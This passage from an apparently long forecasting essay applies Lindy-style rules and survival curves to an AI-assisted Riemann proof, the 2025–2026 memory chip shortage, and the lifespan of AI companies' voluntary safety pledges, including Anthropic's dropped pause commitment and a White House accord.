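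In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859 and which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. In late 2022 the hypothesis had been open for 163 years, and Laplace's rule gave a 2.4% chance that it would be settled within four years.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute Laplace's rule. Events with a 2.4% chance should happen about once in 42 cases, and the rule implied that about 14 of Sempere's 206 conjectures would be solved by late 2026. The proof doesn't favor the constant hazard either, since that implied a 2.3% chance over the same period. The two forecasts are nearly the same for a conjecture this old and differ mainly for younger ones, so the proof is almost no help in judging which is better. That requires counting the solutions across the whole list.

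The proof is stronger evidence about whether the hazard had changed. Suppose that at the end of 2025 a forecaster thought there was a 10% chance that AI had made the Riemann hypothesis 50 times as likely to be settled in a given year as Laplace's rule implied. Its chance of being settled in 2026 was then about 26% if the rate had risen that much and 0.6% if the old rate still held. The proof was therefore about 43 times as likely under the higher rate, which raises her 10% to 83%. Someone who had never considered a jump in the hazard might have attributed the proof to luck.

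But one proof isn't enough to determine the size of the jump. A hundredfold increase would explain the proof even better than a fiftyfold one, and a twentyfold increase would still have given it about an 11% chance. Nor does one proof show that other conjectures became equally vulnerable. The October release is better evidence on this point because it covered thousands of problems and we know roughly how many the model failed to solve, about nine in ten.

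The three-year check in Sempere's test fell due in late 2025, before the results of 2026, so it compares Laplace's rule with the older rate at which people solved conjectures. The five-year check falls due in late 2027 and will cover three years at that rate and two at a much higher one. If the count then exceeds 27, the upper end of the 98% range, Laplace's rule will have failed as a forecast, but mainly because it was applied to calendar years while the work done in each year was growing. Counting the solutions before and after the start of 2026 separately would show how much of the failure came from the rule itself and how much from measuring time in calendar years.

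The pseudo-age that Sempere planned to fit wouldn't help here, because it lowers the early forecasts and can't produce a sudden rise in the hazard of conjectures that have been open for a century. A forecaster who wants to know whether one of the surviving problems will last until 2028 would learn more from how the model failed on it in October and how much better the next model is than from the year it was first posed.

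## Shortages of chips and memory

Forecasters can use more than a memory chip shortage's age to estimate when it will end. These shortages usually end when new factories start producing, and manufacturers announce the opening dates years ahead. A mathematical conjecture, by contrast, can stay open for a century until one new idea settles it.

Hardware shortages matter for AI safety because they slow the training and use of large models, which gives researchers and legislators more time. They also give governments a scarce resource to control. Three companies, Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States, control 95% of the world's memory supply, according to *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, a briefing by the Washington think tank CSIS. While supplies are short, a buyer who loses access to these three has few other suppliers.

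The slowdown is uneven, though. CSIS notes that high prices hardly constrain the largest AI companies, which have multiyear contracts and priority access to the best memory. Smaller companies, universities and even governments must manage with less computation. A shortage could therefore slow a university's safety research more than it slows the training of a frontier model.

### Four bottlenecks

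An AI data center needs memory, processors, advanced packaging and electricity, and any of them can be scarce while the others are plentiful.

DRAM is the working memory in phones, laptops and servers. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM chips. HBM takes more silicon per gigabyte than ordinary DRAM, so converting production lines to HBM reduces the total supply of memory.

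Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors into a single unit, became scarce in 2023. Newswav's *AI boom is reshaping the global memory industry* describes it as a constraint as critical as chip-making itself. Nvidia's AI processors also ran short that year. More recently, graphics processor prices have soared because memory is scarce, according to Hively's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026). The electricity shortage has no single start date because power grids run short at different times in different places.

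Relieving one bottleneck may not increase the number of working AI computers. Samsung plans to open a $34 billion HBM plant in June 2028, but *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks* (Castellano, 2026) explains that the plant will mainly package memory. It can't raise HBM output unless the factories that make the DRAM used in HBM also produce enough of it.

### Dating the memory shortage

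Memory was plentiful in early 2023, when the industry had 31 weeks of stock. TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?* describes conditions as normal by 2024 and dates the steep rise in spot prices (the prices for immediate delivery) to May 2025. A Dell executive quoted in Briefly's *The Daring Attempt to End the Memory Shortage Crisis* measured the rise from September 2025. By late October, the market research firm TrendForce was describing a "structural supply shortage" in *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025).

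September 2025 is a reasonable compromise, and it makes the shortage 15 months old in early December 2026. A forecaster could count the shortage as over after two consecutive quarters of falling contract prices for DRAM. A slowdown in price rises would be a poor test. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that price growth slowed sharply in late 2026 while the shortage got worse. Industry sources expected supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30% to 50% for the next two or three quarters.

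The table applies the basic rule, T/(T + t), where t is 13 months for the end of 2027 and 37 months for the end of 2029.

| Start date | Age | Median end date | 50% interval for the end | Lasts to end of 2027 | Lasts to end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, analysts describe a shortage | 13 months | January 2028 | April 2027 to March 2030 | 50% | 26% |
| September 2025, Dell's starting point | 15 months | March 2028 | May 2027 to September 2030 | 54% | 29% |
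| May 2025, spot prices take off | 19 months | July 2028 | June 2027 to September 2031 | 59% | 34% |
| May 2023, AI processors run short | 43 months | July 2030 | February 2028 to September 2037 | 77% | 54% |

The three start dates for the memory shortage give similar forecasts. Dating the shortage from 2023 moves the median by more than two years and nearly doubles the chance of its lasting through 2029. Using 2023 would be a mistake in a forecast about memory, which was in surplus early that year. It makes more sense in a forecast of how long AI companies will be short of at least one component. But that also requires assuming that such a shortage has continued without a break, which may not be true, because waits for Nvidia's main AI processor shortened considerably in early 2024.

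### Rival forecasts and who profits from them

Memory companies have given some of the longest forecasts. *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage* (Roach, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive made that prediction in July 2026, on the day SK Hynix joined the Nasdaq, and said the shortage would last at least until 2030. In October, the company said it could persist through 2030. The chairman of Adata, a Taiwanese maker of memory modules, thinks it could last another decade, according to *Adata boss predicts memory shortages and soaring DRAM prices will persist* (Udinmwen, 2026). Counting from September 2025, the basic rule gives the shortage a 23% chance of outlasting 2030 and a 12% chance of lasting another decade.

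Many analysts expect the memory shortage to ease sooner than manufacturers do. TrendForce's latest forecast is for steady prices in 2027 and falling prices in 2028, according to Morales (2026) in *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*. The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027 and sees a possible market pullback in 2029, according to Chiang (2026) in *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall*. Wang (2026) goes further in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*. But not all analysts disagree with the manufacturers. In *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle*, written for the research firm Gartner, Masters (2026) expects DRAM supply to stay tight through 2030, but supply of NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off, to stay tight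 only through 2027.

SK Hynix benefits if customers expect a long shortage, because they are then more willing to sign long contracts. It has already committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity this way (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*), and its latest quarterly operating profit was a record $62 billion. A module maker like Adata gains when the chips it already holds rise in price. Some buyers also have a reason to emphasize the shortage. Apple, for instance, wants more freedom to use Chinese memory, and its case is stronger if the shortage will last for years.

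A forecast of a glut helps buyers negotiate lower prices and benefits investors who have bet against memory shares. Castellano, who writes for investors, argues that companies selling chip-making equipment will profit even if memory prices later collapse. TrendForce and Gartner sell research to both sides, so they have less obvious reasons to prefer one date.

These interests are a reason to discount people's statements, but not their purchases. Customers have signed contracts for memory in 2027 and 2028, so they evidently expect it to be worth securing. Investors have been less confident, and by late October SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak. Both groups could be right if the shortage lasts through 2027 and prices then fall.

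### How long earlier cycles lasted

Few records give exact dates for past memory shortages, so forecasters have to rely partly on the dates of upturns, when prices and sales rise. The Bank of Korea follows upturns closely because chips make up so much of South Korea's exports. The table's dates for the smartphone and pandemic upturns come from the bank's research, as described in Financial News' *How Long Will the Unprecedented Semiconductor Boom Last?* (2026). The dates for the 2016 to 2018 price rise come from DRAMeXchange's *DRAM Products to See a Weak Price Trend in 4Q18* (2018).

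| Episode | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone upturn | 2013 | 2015 | 1 to 3 years |
| DRAM price rise during the cloud-computing boom | Mid-2016 | Mid-2018 | 27 months |
| Pandemic upturn | 2020 | 2021 | Up to 2 years |
| Pandemic chip shortage | 2020 | 2023 | About 3 years |
| Current semiconductor upturn | March 2023 | Still running in July 2026 | At least 40 months |

The two pandemic episodes share a cause, so they provide less evidence than two independent cases would. They also ended at different times. Memory makers had a glut in early 2023, while some other chips were still hard to get.

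If the present shortage began in September 2025 and lasts between 27 months and three years, it will end between December 2027 and September 2028. The semiconductor upturn that includes this shortage is already unusually long. The Bank of Korea found that five upturns between 2000 and 2020 lasted 29 months on average, according to Financial News' *Is the semiconductor boom over?* (2026).

A longer record suggests that the hazard rises with age. *Semiconductor Cycle Analysis and the Outlook for Renewed Revenue Growth* (Ford, 2019) lists nine completed cycles in worldwide chip revenue since 1978, measured from one low point in annual growth to the next. They lasted 37, 44, 47, 48, 48, 48, 54, 61 and 82 months. None ended in its first three years, but seven ended in the next 18 months. The nine cycles spent a combined 110 months in that age range, so the hazard there was about 0.76 a year.

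The basic rule predicts these cycles poorly. It gives a one-year-old cycle a 33% chance of lasting to three years, but all nine did. It gives a three-year-old cycle a 50% chance of lasting to six years, but only one of the nine did. The definition explains part of this pattern, since a full cycle includes both a boom and a slump and so is unlikely to end within a few months. Ford's figures also cover all chips, not just memory. They are stronger evidence that the industry's booms have a typical length than that a shortage can be counted on to last three years.

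### Factories on the way

Agricultural economists described a similar cycle in pig prices a century ago. When prices are high, farmers raise more pigs, which push the price down when they later reach the market. Memory makers face a longer delay. Silicon Almanac's *The memory cycle* simulates a market in which manufacturers order more capacity when prices are high. If factories open immediately, the price settles within 10% of cost in under four years. If they take two years to build, the price is still swinging between 0.77 and 1.31 times cost at the end of the simulation.

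New factories often take longer than two years to start production. Samsung brought its first line at Pyeongtaek into mass production in about two years, but Micron, which broke ground in Idaho in September 2022 and planned to start production in 2025, now expects its first output there in mid-2027. Micron also bought an existing building in Taiwan and expects meaningful shipments from it at about the same time. TrendForce expects new capacity across the industry to ramp up from the second half of 2027 and to add substantial output only in 2028.

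So the chance of the shortage ending in any given month is probably low now and will rise as these factories open. A Lindy prior doesn't fit this pattern, because it lengthens the expected wait with each further month of shortage, when each month also brings the new factories closer to opening.

The next table shows how much this matters. The rising-hazard forecast assumes a hazard of 0.2 a year until the end of 2027, to allow for a sudden fall in AI spending, and 0.8 a year afterwards, close to the later hazard in Ford's cycles. Both numbers are judgments. The middle column adds a pseudo-age of 29 months, the average length of the Bank of Korea's five upturns.

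| | Basic rule | With a pseudo-age of 29 months | Rising hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasts to end of 2027 | 54% | 77% | 81% |
| Lasts to end of 2029 | 29% | 54% | 16% |
| Median end date | March 2028 | August 2030 | August 2028 |
| 50% interval for the end | May 2027 to September 2030 | February 2028 to December 2037 | February 2028 to June 2029 |

The basic rule's median is only five months earlier than the rising-hazard forecast's, but its interval is more than twice as wide. Adding the pseudo-age brings the forecast for 2027 close to the rising-hazard one but makes the forecast for 2029 much worse, because the rule still assumes that the hazard falls with age. The resulting forecast would badly mislead a legislator who needs hardware to stay scarce through 2029.

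The factory dates are uncertain too. Micron's Idaho factory has already been delayed by more than a year. If the hazard rises a year late, at the start of 2029, the chance of the shortage lasting through 2029 goes up from 16% to 30%.

### Has AI broken the cycle?

Some people in the industry think the old cycles are a poor guide. Dan Kim of the research firm TechInsights told a seminar at South Korea's parliament in September 2026 that the shortage would last much longer than the few quarters some expect. He cited rapidly growing AI demand, factories that take three years or more to build, and the extra silicon that HBM requires (박, 2026, *AI가 바꾼 공식…"메모리 공급난, 몇 분기로 안 끝난다*). He also argued that demand won't fall easily now that AI companies are starting to make money.

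The Bank of Korea adds that manufacturers make much of their advanced memory to order, so they can't expand output in advance as they used to. They have also been cautious about building since the last slump, when Micron lost $5.83 billion in one financial year. IDC (2026), another research firm, considers this restraint deliberate. The number of major DRAM suppliers fell from about 20 in the mid-1990s to six by 2022, so each manufacturer has less reason to fear that a rival will take its customers if it builds slowly.

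These are good reasons to expect a longer shortage than usual, but weaker reasons to expect that its chance of ending won't rise as it continues, because long construction times only delay new supply. The restraint may also be ending. Castellano points out that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are all adding capacity that will arrive in 2028 and 2029, much as earlier manufacturers did before a bust. The Japanese company Elpida blamed its 2012 insolvency partly on the industry's factory investments of 2006 and 2007, after which supply far exceeded demand.

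AI could break the cycle only if demand kept growing at least as fast as the new factories can add supply. Bank of Korea researchers doubted in April 2026 that it would. They thought AI companies would find it difficult after 2027 to keep expanding investment at the pace of 2025 and 2026, partly because the companies increasingly have to borrow to pay for it. TechInsights says in *The Chip Insider® AI semiconductors HBM Memory market* that memory is still cyclical but less so than before, since most HBM isn't a commodity that buyers can get from any supplier.

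China could also shorten the shortage of ordinary DRAM. Its largest memory maker, CXMT, had 9.5% of branded DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and is expanding quickly, but US restrictions keep it almost entirely out of the American market. If those restrictions were loosened, phone and laptop makers would benefit well before the supply of HBM improved much.

### The record of earlier predictions

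Forecasters have several times predicted relief or a downturn too early during this boom. In September 2023, Mark Liu, then chairman of the chipmaker TSMC, said that the shortage of advanced packaging should ease in about a year and a half, or by early 2025. But Newswav reported that packaging was still a critical bottleneck after manufacturers had already committed their HBM output for 2026. The basic rule would have done no better. If the shortage began in May 2023, it was four months old when Liu spoke, and the rule would have given it only an 18% chance of lasting another 18 months.

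Forecasts of when the processor shortage would end are harder to score unless people agree on a test beforehand. Someone who predicted in 2023 that it would end in 2024 could point to the shorter waits that year, but a critic could point to the sharp rise in prices in late 2026.

The Bank of Korea has repeatedly extended its forecast for the same upturn. In May 2024 it expected the upturn to last at least until mid-2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Market to Rise Until First Half of Next Year*. In November 2025 it expected strength through 2026 but was unsure about 2027, according to Deep News' *Bank of Korea Forecasts Semiconductor Boom to Last* (2025). By April 2026 it expected the upturn to last until mid-2027, and by July until the end of 2027.

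The first of these forecasts held, since the upturn was still running in July 2026. But the bank gave only minimum durations, which are easier to get right than an end date. In the eight months from November to July, it moved its minimum later by a year. The basic rule's estimate would have moved faster. When the bank made its first forecast, the rule, counting from March 2023, would have given a median end date of July 2025. By July 2026, that date would have been November 2029.

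TrendForce's forecast also lagged behind the market. In May 2026 it raised its forecast for that year's memory sales by 61%, from $551.6 billion to $889.3 billion (*Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand*, 2026).

In the previous boom, forecasters made the opposite error. In August 2018, DRAMeXchange, a division of TrendForce, warned that DRAM prices might weaken after nine quarters of growth, although the industry had expected them to stay flat. A month later, TrendForce's *DRAM Products May Experience Steeper Price Decline of 5% QoQ in 4Q18* (2018) raised the forecast fall for the next quarter from 1–3% to 5%. Worldwide DRAM sales then fell 37% in 2019. Analysts saw the downturn only a few weeks ahead and at first expected it to be mild, so a forecaster in December 2026 shouldn't take much comfort or alarm from prices still rising.

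## Voluntary commitments by AI companies

A company can withdraw a voluntary promise within hours, often without warning, whereas a memory maker needs years to open a factory. A forecaster therefore has fewer dates to work from, and the age of a promise seems more useful than the age of a shortage was. The best-documented case is the promise by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to pause if its safeguards fell behind its technology.

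The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated September 19, 2023, described levels of AI capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards that each level required. Anthropic committed in it to pausing "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). It dropped the commitment after 889 days, in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026.

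On October 15, 2024, when version 2.0 took effect, the promise was 392 days old and had 497 days left. A forecast made that day using the basic rule would have put the chance of the promise ending within those 497 days at 56% (497/889). The median predicted end date would have been November 11, 2025, three and a half months too early, and the 50% range would have run from February 2025 to January 2028.

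This result is only weak evidence for the rule. The 56% is the share of the promise's life that still lay ahead on that day. The rule gives more than a 50% chance of an ending by February 24, 2026, when applied on any date in the first half of the promise's life, and less than 50% in the second half. On May 14, 2025, it would have given 32%, and a week before the end, less than 1%. Someone who already knows the outcome can make the rule look good or bad by choosing the date. This promise is also a popular example largely because it ended. Even taken at face value, the result favors the rule by only 1.4 to 1 over a forecaster who said 40%.

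### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic's main reason was competition. Anthropic argues in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark also quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

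Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced version 3.0. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, but its models began passing most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. A long laboratory trial didn't show that the risk was high either. Governments had also acted more slowly than it had hoped, and one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for later levels.

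Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for it for about a year. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) describes the old commitments as a design flaw. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next important thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect the models from state-backed hackers by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He thinks people should judge each policy change on its merits, without presuming that any loosening is dishonorable.

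Critics mostly object to how Anthropic had described the promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to abandon it. He thinks the old policy was unworkable and that the company was right to drop it, but that people should still hold it accountable for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz agrees that withdrawing openly is better than quietly breaking the promise. He also points out that version 2.0 let Anthropic lower its safeguards only if a rival had reached a threshold without equivalent ones, whereas the new version lets Anthropic be the first to reach a threshold with lower safeguards.

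Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research group GovAI, worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. On balance, they still prefer the change to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't follow. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to ever pause.

Anthropic had put the safeguards for one higher level in place in May 2025, at what it called reasonable cost, and its promise had never forced it to stop. It withdrew the promise as the need for more expensive safeguards came closer. Keeping a promise for more than two years while it required little is weak evidence of what a company will do once it requires much more. In 2025, a forecaster would have learned more from asking when Anthropic's models would reach the next threshold, and whether the company could afford the safeguards, than from the promise's age.

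### One policy, several conditions

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of the policy, so we can see how much the forecast depends on which condition we choose. The table gives the basic rule's forecasts as of February 1, 2026, about three weeks before version 3.0.

| Condition | Start | Age | Chance of another year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's exact text | May 14, 2025 | 263 days | 42% | Ended 23 days later |
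| The pause clause as worded in version 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | 474 days | 56% | Ended 23 days later |
| Any unilateral promise to pause | September 19, 2023 | 866 days | 70% | Ended 23 days later |
| Having a published policy | September 19, 2023 | 866 days | 70% | Still in force in July 2026 |

The rule gives the last two conditions the same forecast because they are the same age, but only one was about to end. A forecaster could have told them apart by considering how much each burdened the company. Publishing a policy takes little effort, and laws in California, New York and the European Union were starting to require something similar.

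The second row is there because Anthropic had already weakened the pause clause once. According to Williams and Freund, version 1.0 allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe. Version 2.0 extended this to any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. If that change counts as the end, the original promise lasted 392 days. Someone could also argue that the promise survives, since version 3.4 still commits Anthropic to delaying a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead and if it can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

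The exact text of a policy is a poor condition to forecast for most purposes. Anthropic replaced eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and the median version lasted about six weeks. Some of the changes made the policy stricter. Version 3.2, for instance, gave the trust that oversees Anthropic the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

Anthropic also dropped or changed smaller promises that had attracted little attention. After 559 days, it dropped a promise to define its tests for each new level of capability before its models reached the level below. It had also promised to test its models every three months, but missed one deadline by three days and then changed the interval to six months. In February 2026 it promised to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance, and 134 days later it reduced this to a promise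 to share them with at least 200 employees.

### What other companies did

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, reports in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if redlines are approached". For the index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. One reviewer noted that OpenAI's framework now allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to competitors.

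Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against AI risk and that its panel includes several people who share its concerns. This is a good reason to be cautious about the grades, which depend on judgment, but a weaker reason to doubt that the pledges changed, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

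The next table lists 19 promises by AI companies and covers events through June 3, 2026. A promise counts as ended when the company withdraws it, weakens it or misses its deadline. Seven of the promises come from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

| Promise | Made | Outcome | Years kept |
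|---|---|---|---|
| xAI: finish its draft safety framework within three months | February 10, 2025 | Missed the deadline | 0.24 |
| Mistral and Z.ai: publish a safety framework (two promises) | May 21, 2024 | Missed the deadline | 0.73 |
| OpenAI: devote a fifth of its computation to alignment research | July 5, 2023 | Dissolved the team on May 17, 2024 | 0.87 |
| Anthropic: no mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons in Pentagon work | July 14, 2025 | Kept | 0.89 so far |
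| Anthropic: maintain stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | May 22, 2025 | Kept | 1.03 so far |
| Meta: stop developing a model that is too dangerous | February 3, 2025 | Weakened by April 7, 2026 | 1.17 |
| Meta: no military use of its Llama models | July 18, 2023 | Made exceptions on November 4, 2024 | 1.30 |
| OpenAI: hold back dangerous models whatever competitors do | December 18, 2023 | Weakened on April 15, 2025 | 1.33 |
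| Anthropic: define tests for the next level in advance | September 19, 2023 | Dropped on March 31, 2025 | 1.53 |
| Google DeepMind: pause if safeguards aren't ready | May 17, 2024 | Voided by April 17, 2026 | 1.92 |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI: publish a safety framework (five promises) | May 21, 2024 | Kept | 2.03 so far |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | September 19, 2023 | Dropped on February 24, 2026 | 2.43 |
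| OpenAI: cap its investors' profits | March 11, 2019 | Removed the cap on October 28, 2025 | 6.63 |
| Google: no AI for weapons | June 7, 2018 | Removed the pledge on February 4, 2025 | 6.66 |

Several of these dates are judgment calls. OpenAI never formally withdrew its promise to give one of its teams a fifth of the computation it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. The table counts the promise as ended when the company dissolved that team. The institute doesn't date the changes at Google DeepMind and Meta, so the table uses the latest version of each framework, which may overstate how long those two promises lasted. xAI had only a draft framework by the Paris summit, which a stricter judge would count as a miss. The table omits OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare" uses, which the company removed in January 2024, because the ban's start date is unclear.

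### A survival curve

The Kaplan–Meier method turns this list into a survival curve. The last column is the running product of the fractions beside it.

| Years | Under observation | Ended | Continued | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 19 | 1 | 18/19 | 95% |
| 0.73 | 18 | 2 | 16/18 | 84% |
| 0.87 | 16 | 1 | 15/16 | 79% |
| 1.17 | 13 | 1 | 12/13 | 73% |
| 1.30 | 12 | 1 | 11/12 | 67% |
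| 1.33 | 11 | 1 | 10/11 | 61% |
| 1.53 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 55% |
| 1.92 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 49% |
| 2.43 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 32% |
| 6.63 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 16% |
| 6.66 | 1 | 1 | 0/1 | 0% |

The number of promises under observation falls from 15 to 13 after the 0.87-year row because Anthropic was still keeping two of its promises when the record ended. Five more drop out at 2.03 years for the same reason.

The median lifetime is 1.9 years. A promise that has lasted one year has a 62% chance of lasting a second (49% divided by 79%), compared with 50% under the basic rule. The curve gives little information about older promises, because only three were observed for more than 2.03 years.

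The hazard was about 0.23 a year in the first year, 0.49 in the second and 0.30 after that, whereas the basic rule assumes it falls steadily with age. Norwegian marriages and national constitutions follow a similar pattern. With 12 endings, the pattern in the commitments could easily be chance, but a plausible explanation is that companies rarely abandon a promise while people still remember the announcement.

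The curve's main weakness is that most of the promises are on the list because journalists or campaigners noticed that a company had broken them. The Seoul promises of the seven signatories that the institute reviewed are an exception, because they all started on the same day and we can follow every one. Five of those seven signatories (71%) were still keeping their promises after two years, compared with a Kaplan–Meier estimate of 31% for the other 12 promises.

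Selection explains only part of the gap. The Seoul promises required a company to publish a document, while most of the others required it to give something up. Five of the 19 promises are also Anthropic's, partly because it publishes a detailed record of its changes. A company that promises nothing, or never reports its lapses, looks better than it should in a list like this.

The endings aren't independent either, so the 19 promises provide less information than 19 separate cases would. All four pause promises ended within about a year, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that all the developers now exempt themselves from strict rules if competitors don't follow similar ones. Google's weapons pledge and OpenAI's profit cap, by far the oldest promises, both predate the commercial race that ChatGPT set off in late 2022, and both ended in 2025.

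In February 2026 Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to allow any lawful use of its models, keeping its promise to limit their use in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered commanders to remove its products from their systems. Keeping the promise under this pressure is better evidence of commitment than keeping it for several years without a test would have been. However, the company could refuse this demand immediately, whereas competitive pressure builds over years.

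### Pledges in other industries

Older pledges have similar weaknesses. Companies that join the UN Global Compact, which began in 2000, promise to follow principles on human rights, labor, the environment and corruption, and to report on their progress every year. The organization has expelled thousands of companies that stopped reporting. Expulsion gives each failure a clear date, but the date is late because a company that misses a report gets time to catch up. A member can also keep filing reports while changing little in its operations, so a long membership may be better evidence that a company kept reporting than that it followed the principles. The same could be true of the safety frameworks in the table.

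The Net-Zero Banking Alliance shows how quickly a group pledge can collapse. It began on April 21, 2021 with 43 banks, which promised to cut the emissions linked to their lending to net zero by 2050. The six largest American banks all left between December 6, 2024 and January 7, 2025, and the alliance closed on October 3, 2025, after four and a half years. On the day before the first of the six left, the basic rule gave a 19% chance that the alliance would close by that October date. A forecaster who followed the news would have given a higher chance, because Donald Trump had just won the presidential election and Republican politicians had been accusing climate alliances of breaking antitrust law.

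Scientists have sometimes kept a research pause for its full planned length. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to put off certain gene-splicing experiments until they could hold a conference. Scientists met at Asilomar, California, the following February and replaced the pause with safety rules. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in work that made bird flu spread more easily between mammals. The pause lasted 369 days because they needed more time to agree on safeguards.

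A pause with a scheduled end is better forecast from its schedule than from its age. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. On December 6, six days after the announcement, the basic rule gave the delay only a 14% chance of lasting six weeks in total. That is far too low, because the delay was short and the company had just announced it and had little reason to end it early. It would be better to start from the January date and allow for an overrun like the one in the flu research pause.

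### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord was 68 days old on December 6. The table gives the chance that it lasts another year without the White House or any of the companies formally withdrawing.

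| Method | Chance of another year |
|---|---|
| Basic rule | 16% |
| Pseudo-age of 1.9 years, the median of the 19 promises | 68% |
| Pseudo-age of 2.4 years, the life of Anthropic's pause promise | 72% |
| Survival curve for the 19 promises | 73% |

The basic rule's answer is hard to believe, since 79% of the promises lasted at least a year, even on a list full of famous failures. The other three answers agree closely, but that is little reassurance because they all rely on the same few cases.

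They also treat the accord as a single promise. If each of the six companies had a 72% chance of staying for another year and decided independently, the chance that all six would stay would be only 14%. The true figure is probably much closer to 72%, because the companies share a reason to stay, which is to avoid offending the administration. A change in the administration's attitude could therefore release them all at once, as happened with the banks.

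The accord's deadlines should soon change the forecast. The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed to set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that missing the date carries no penalty. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews.

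An invented example shows how much the first deadline could matter. Suppose a forecaster thinks the accord is equally likely to be serious, with a hazard of 0.1 a year, or mostly for show, with a hazard of 1.0. This gives the accord a 64% chance of lasting another year. She puts the chance that all six companies meet the deadline at 90% if the accord is serious and 40% if it isn't. If they all hire auditors in time, her forecast rises to 74%. If any of them fails, it falls to 44%, even though nobody has formally withdrawn. Either result would change her forecast far more than learning only that the accord had lasted another four weeks.

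Judging by the record, the large companies will probably meet the deadline. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all published safety frameworks in time for the Paris summit. But hiring an auditor will be easier than heeding one who objects to a model the company wants to release.

The audits would last longer if the law required them. According to the Future of Life Institute, an Illinois law, SB 315, requires independent audits, so some companies may need auditors whatever happens to the accord. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering turning the accord into binding regulation. If it did, the voluntary accord might end early while the audits continued, so a regulator should forecast the two separately.

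Competitors' conduct may matter more than either. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because it expected rivals to carry on, and the accord binds no Chinese company. If a developer outside the accord took the lead with models that no auditor had checked, every signatory would have the same excuse to leave. A forecaster should also cut her estimate sharply if one of the six withdrew, since the others would then compete with an American company that no longer had to wait for an auditor.

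## Capability plateaus and continuing trends

As its models neared the next danger threshold, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so how long such promises last depends partly on how long AI systems keep improving. In his May 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests a way to estimate this solely from how long the improvement has already lasted. He is answering people who dismiss AI forecasts on the grounds that every exponential trend eventually flattens into an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid.

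Alexander agrees that the trend will eventually flatten, but sees no reason to think it will do so just as someone is making a forecast. He thinks the best forecasts come from understanding what drives the trend. He argues that someone who distrusts such models and treats AI progress as a black box should fall back on Lindy's law. Most people date the current era of AI scaling from 2019, so the trend was seven years old and might last, on average, another seven. He puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%.

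### Checking the arithmetic

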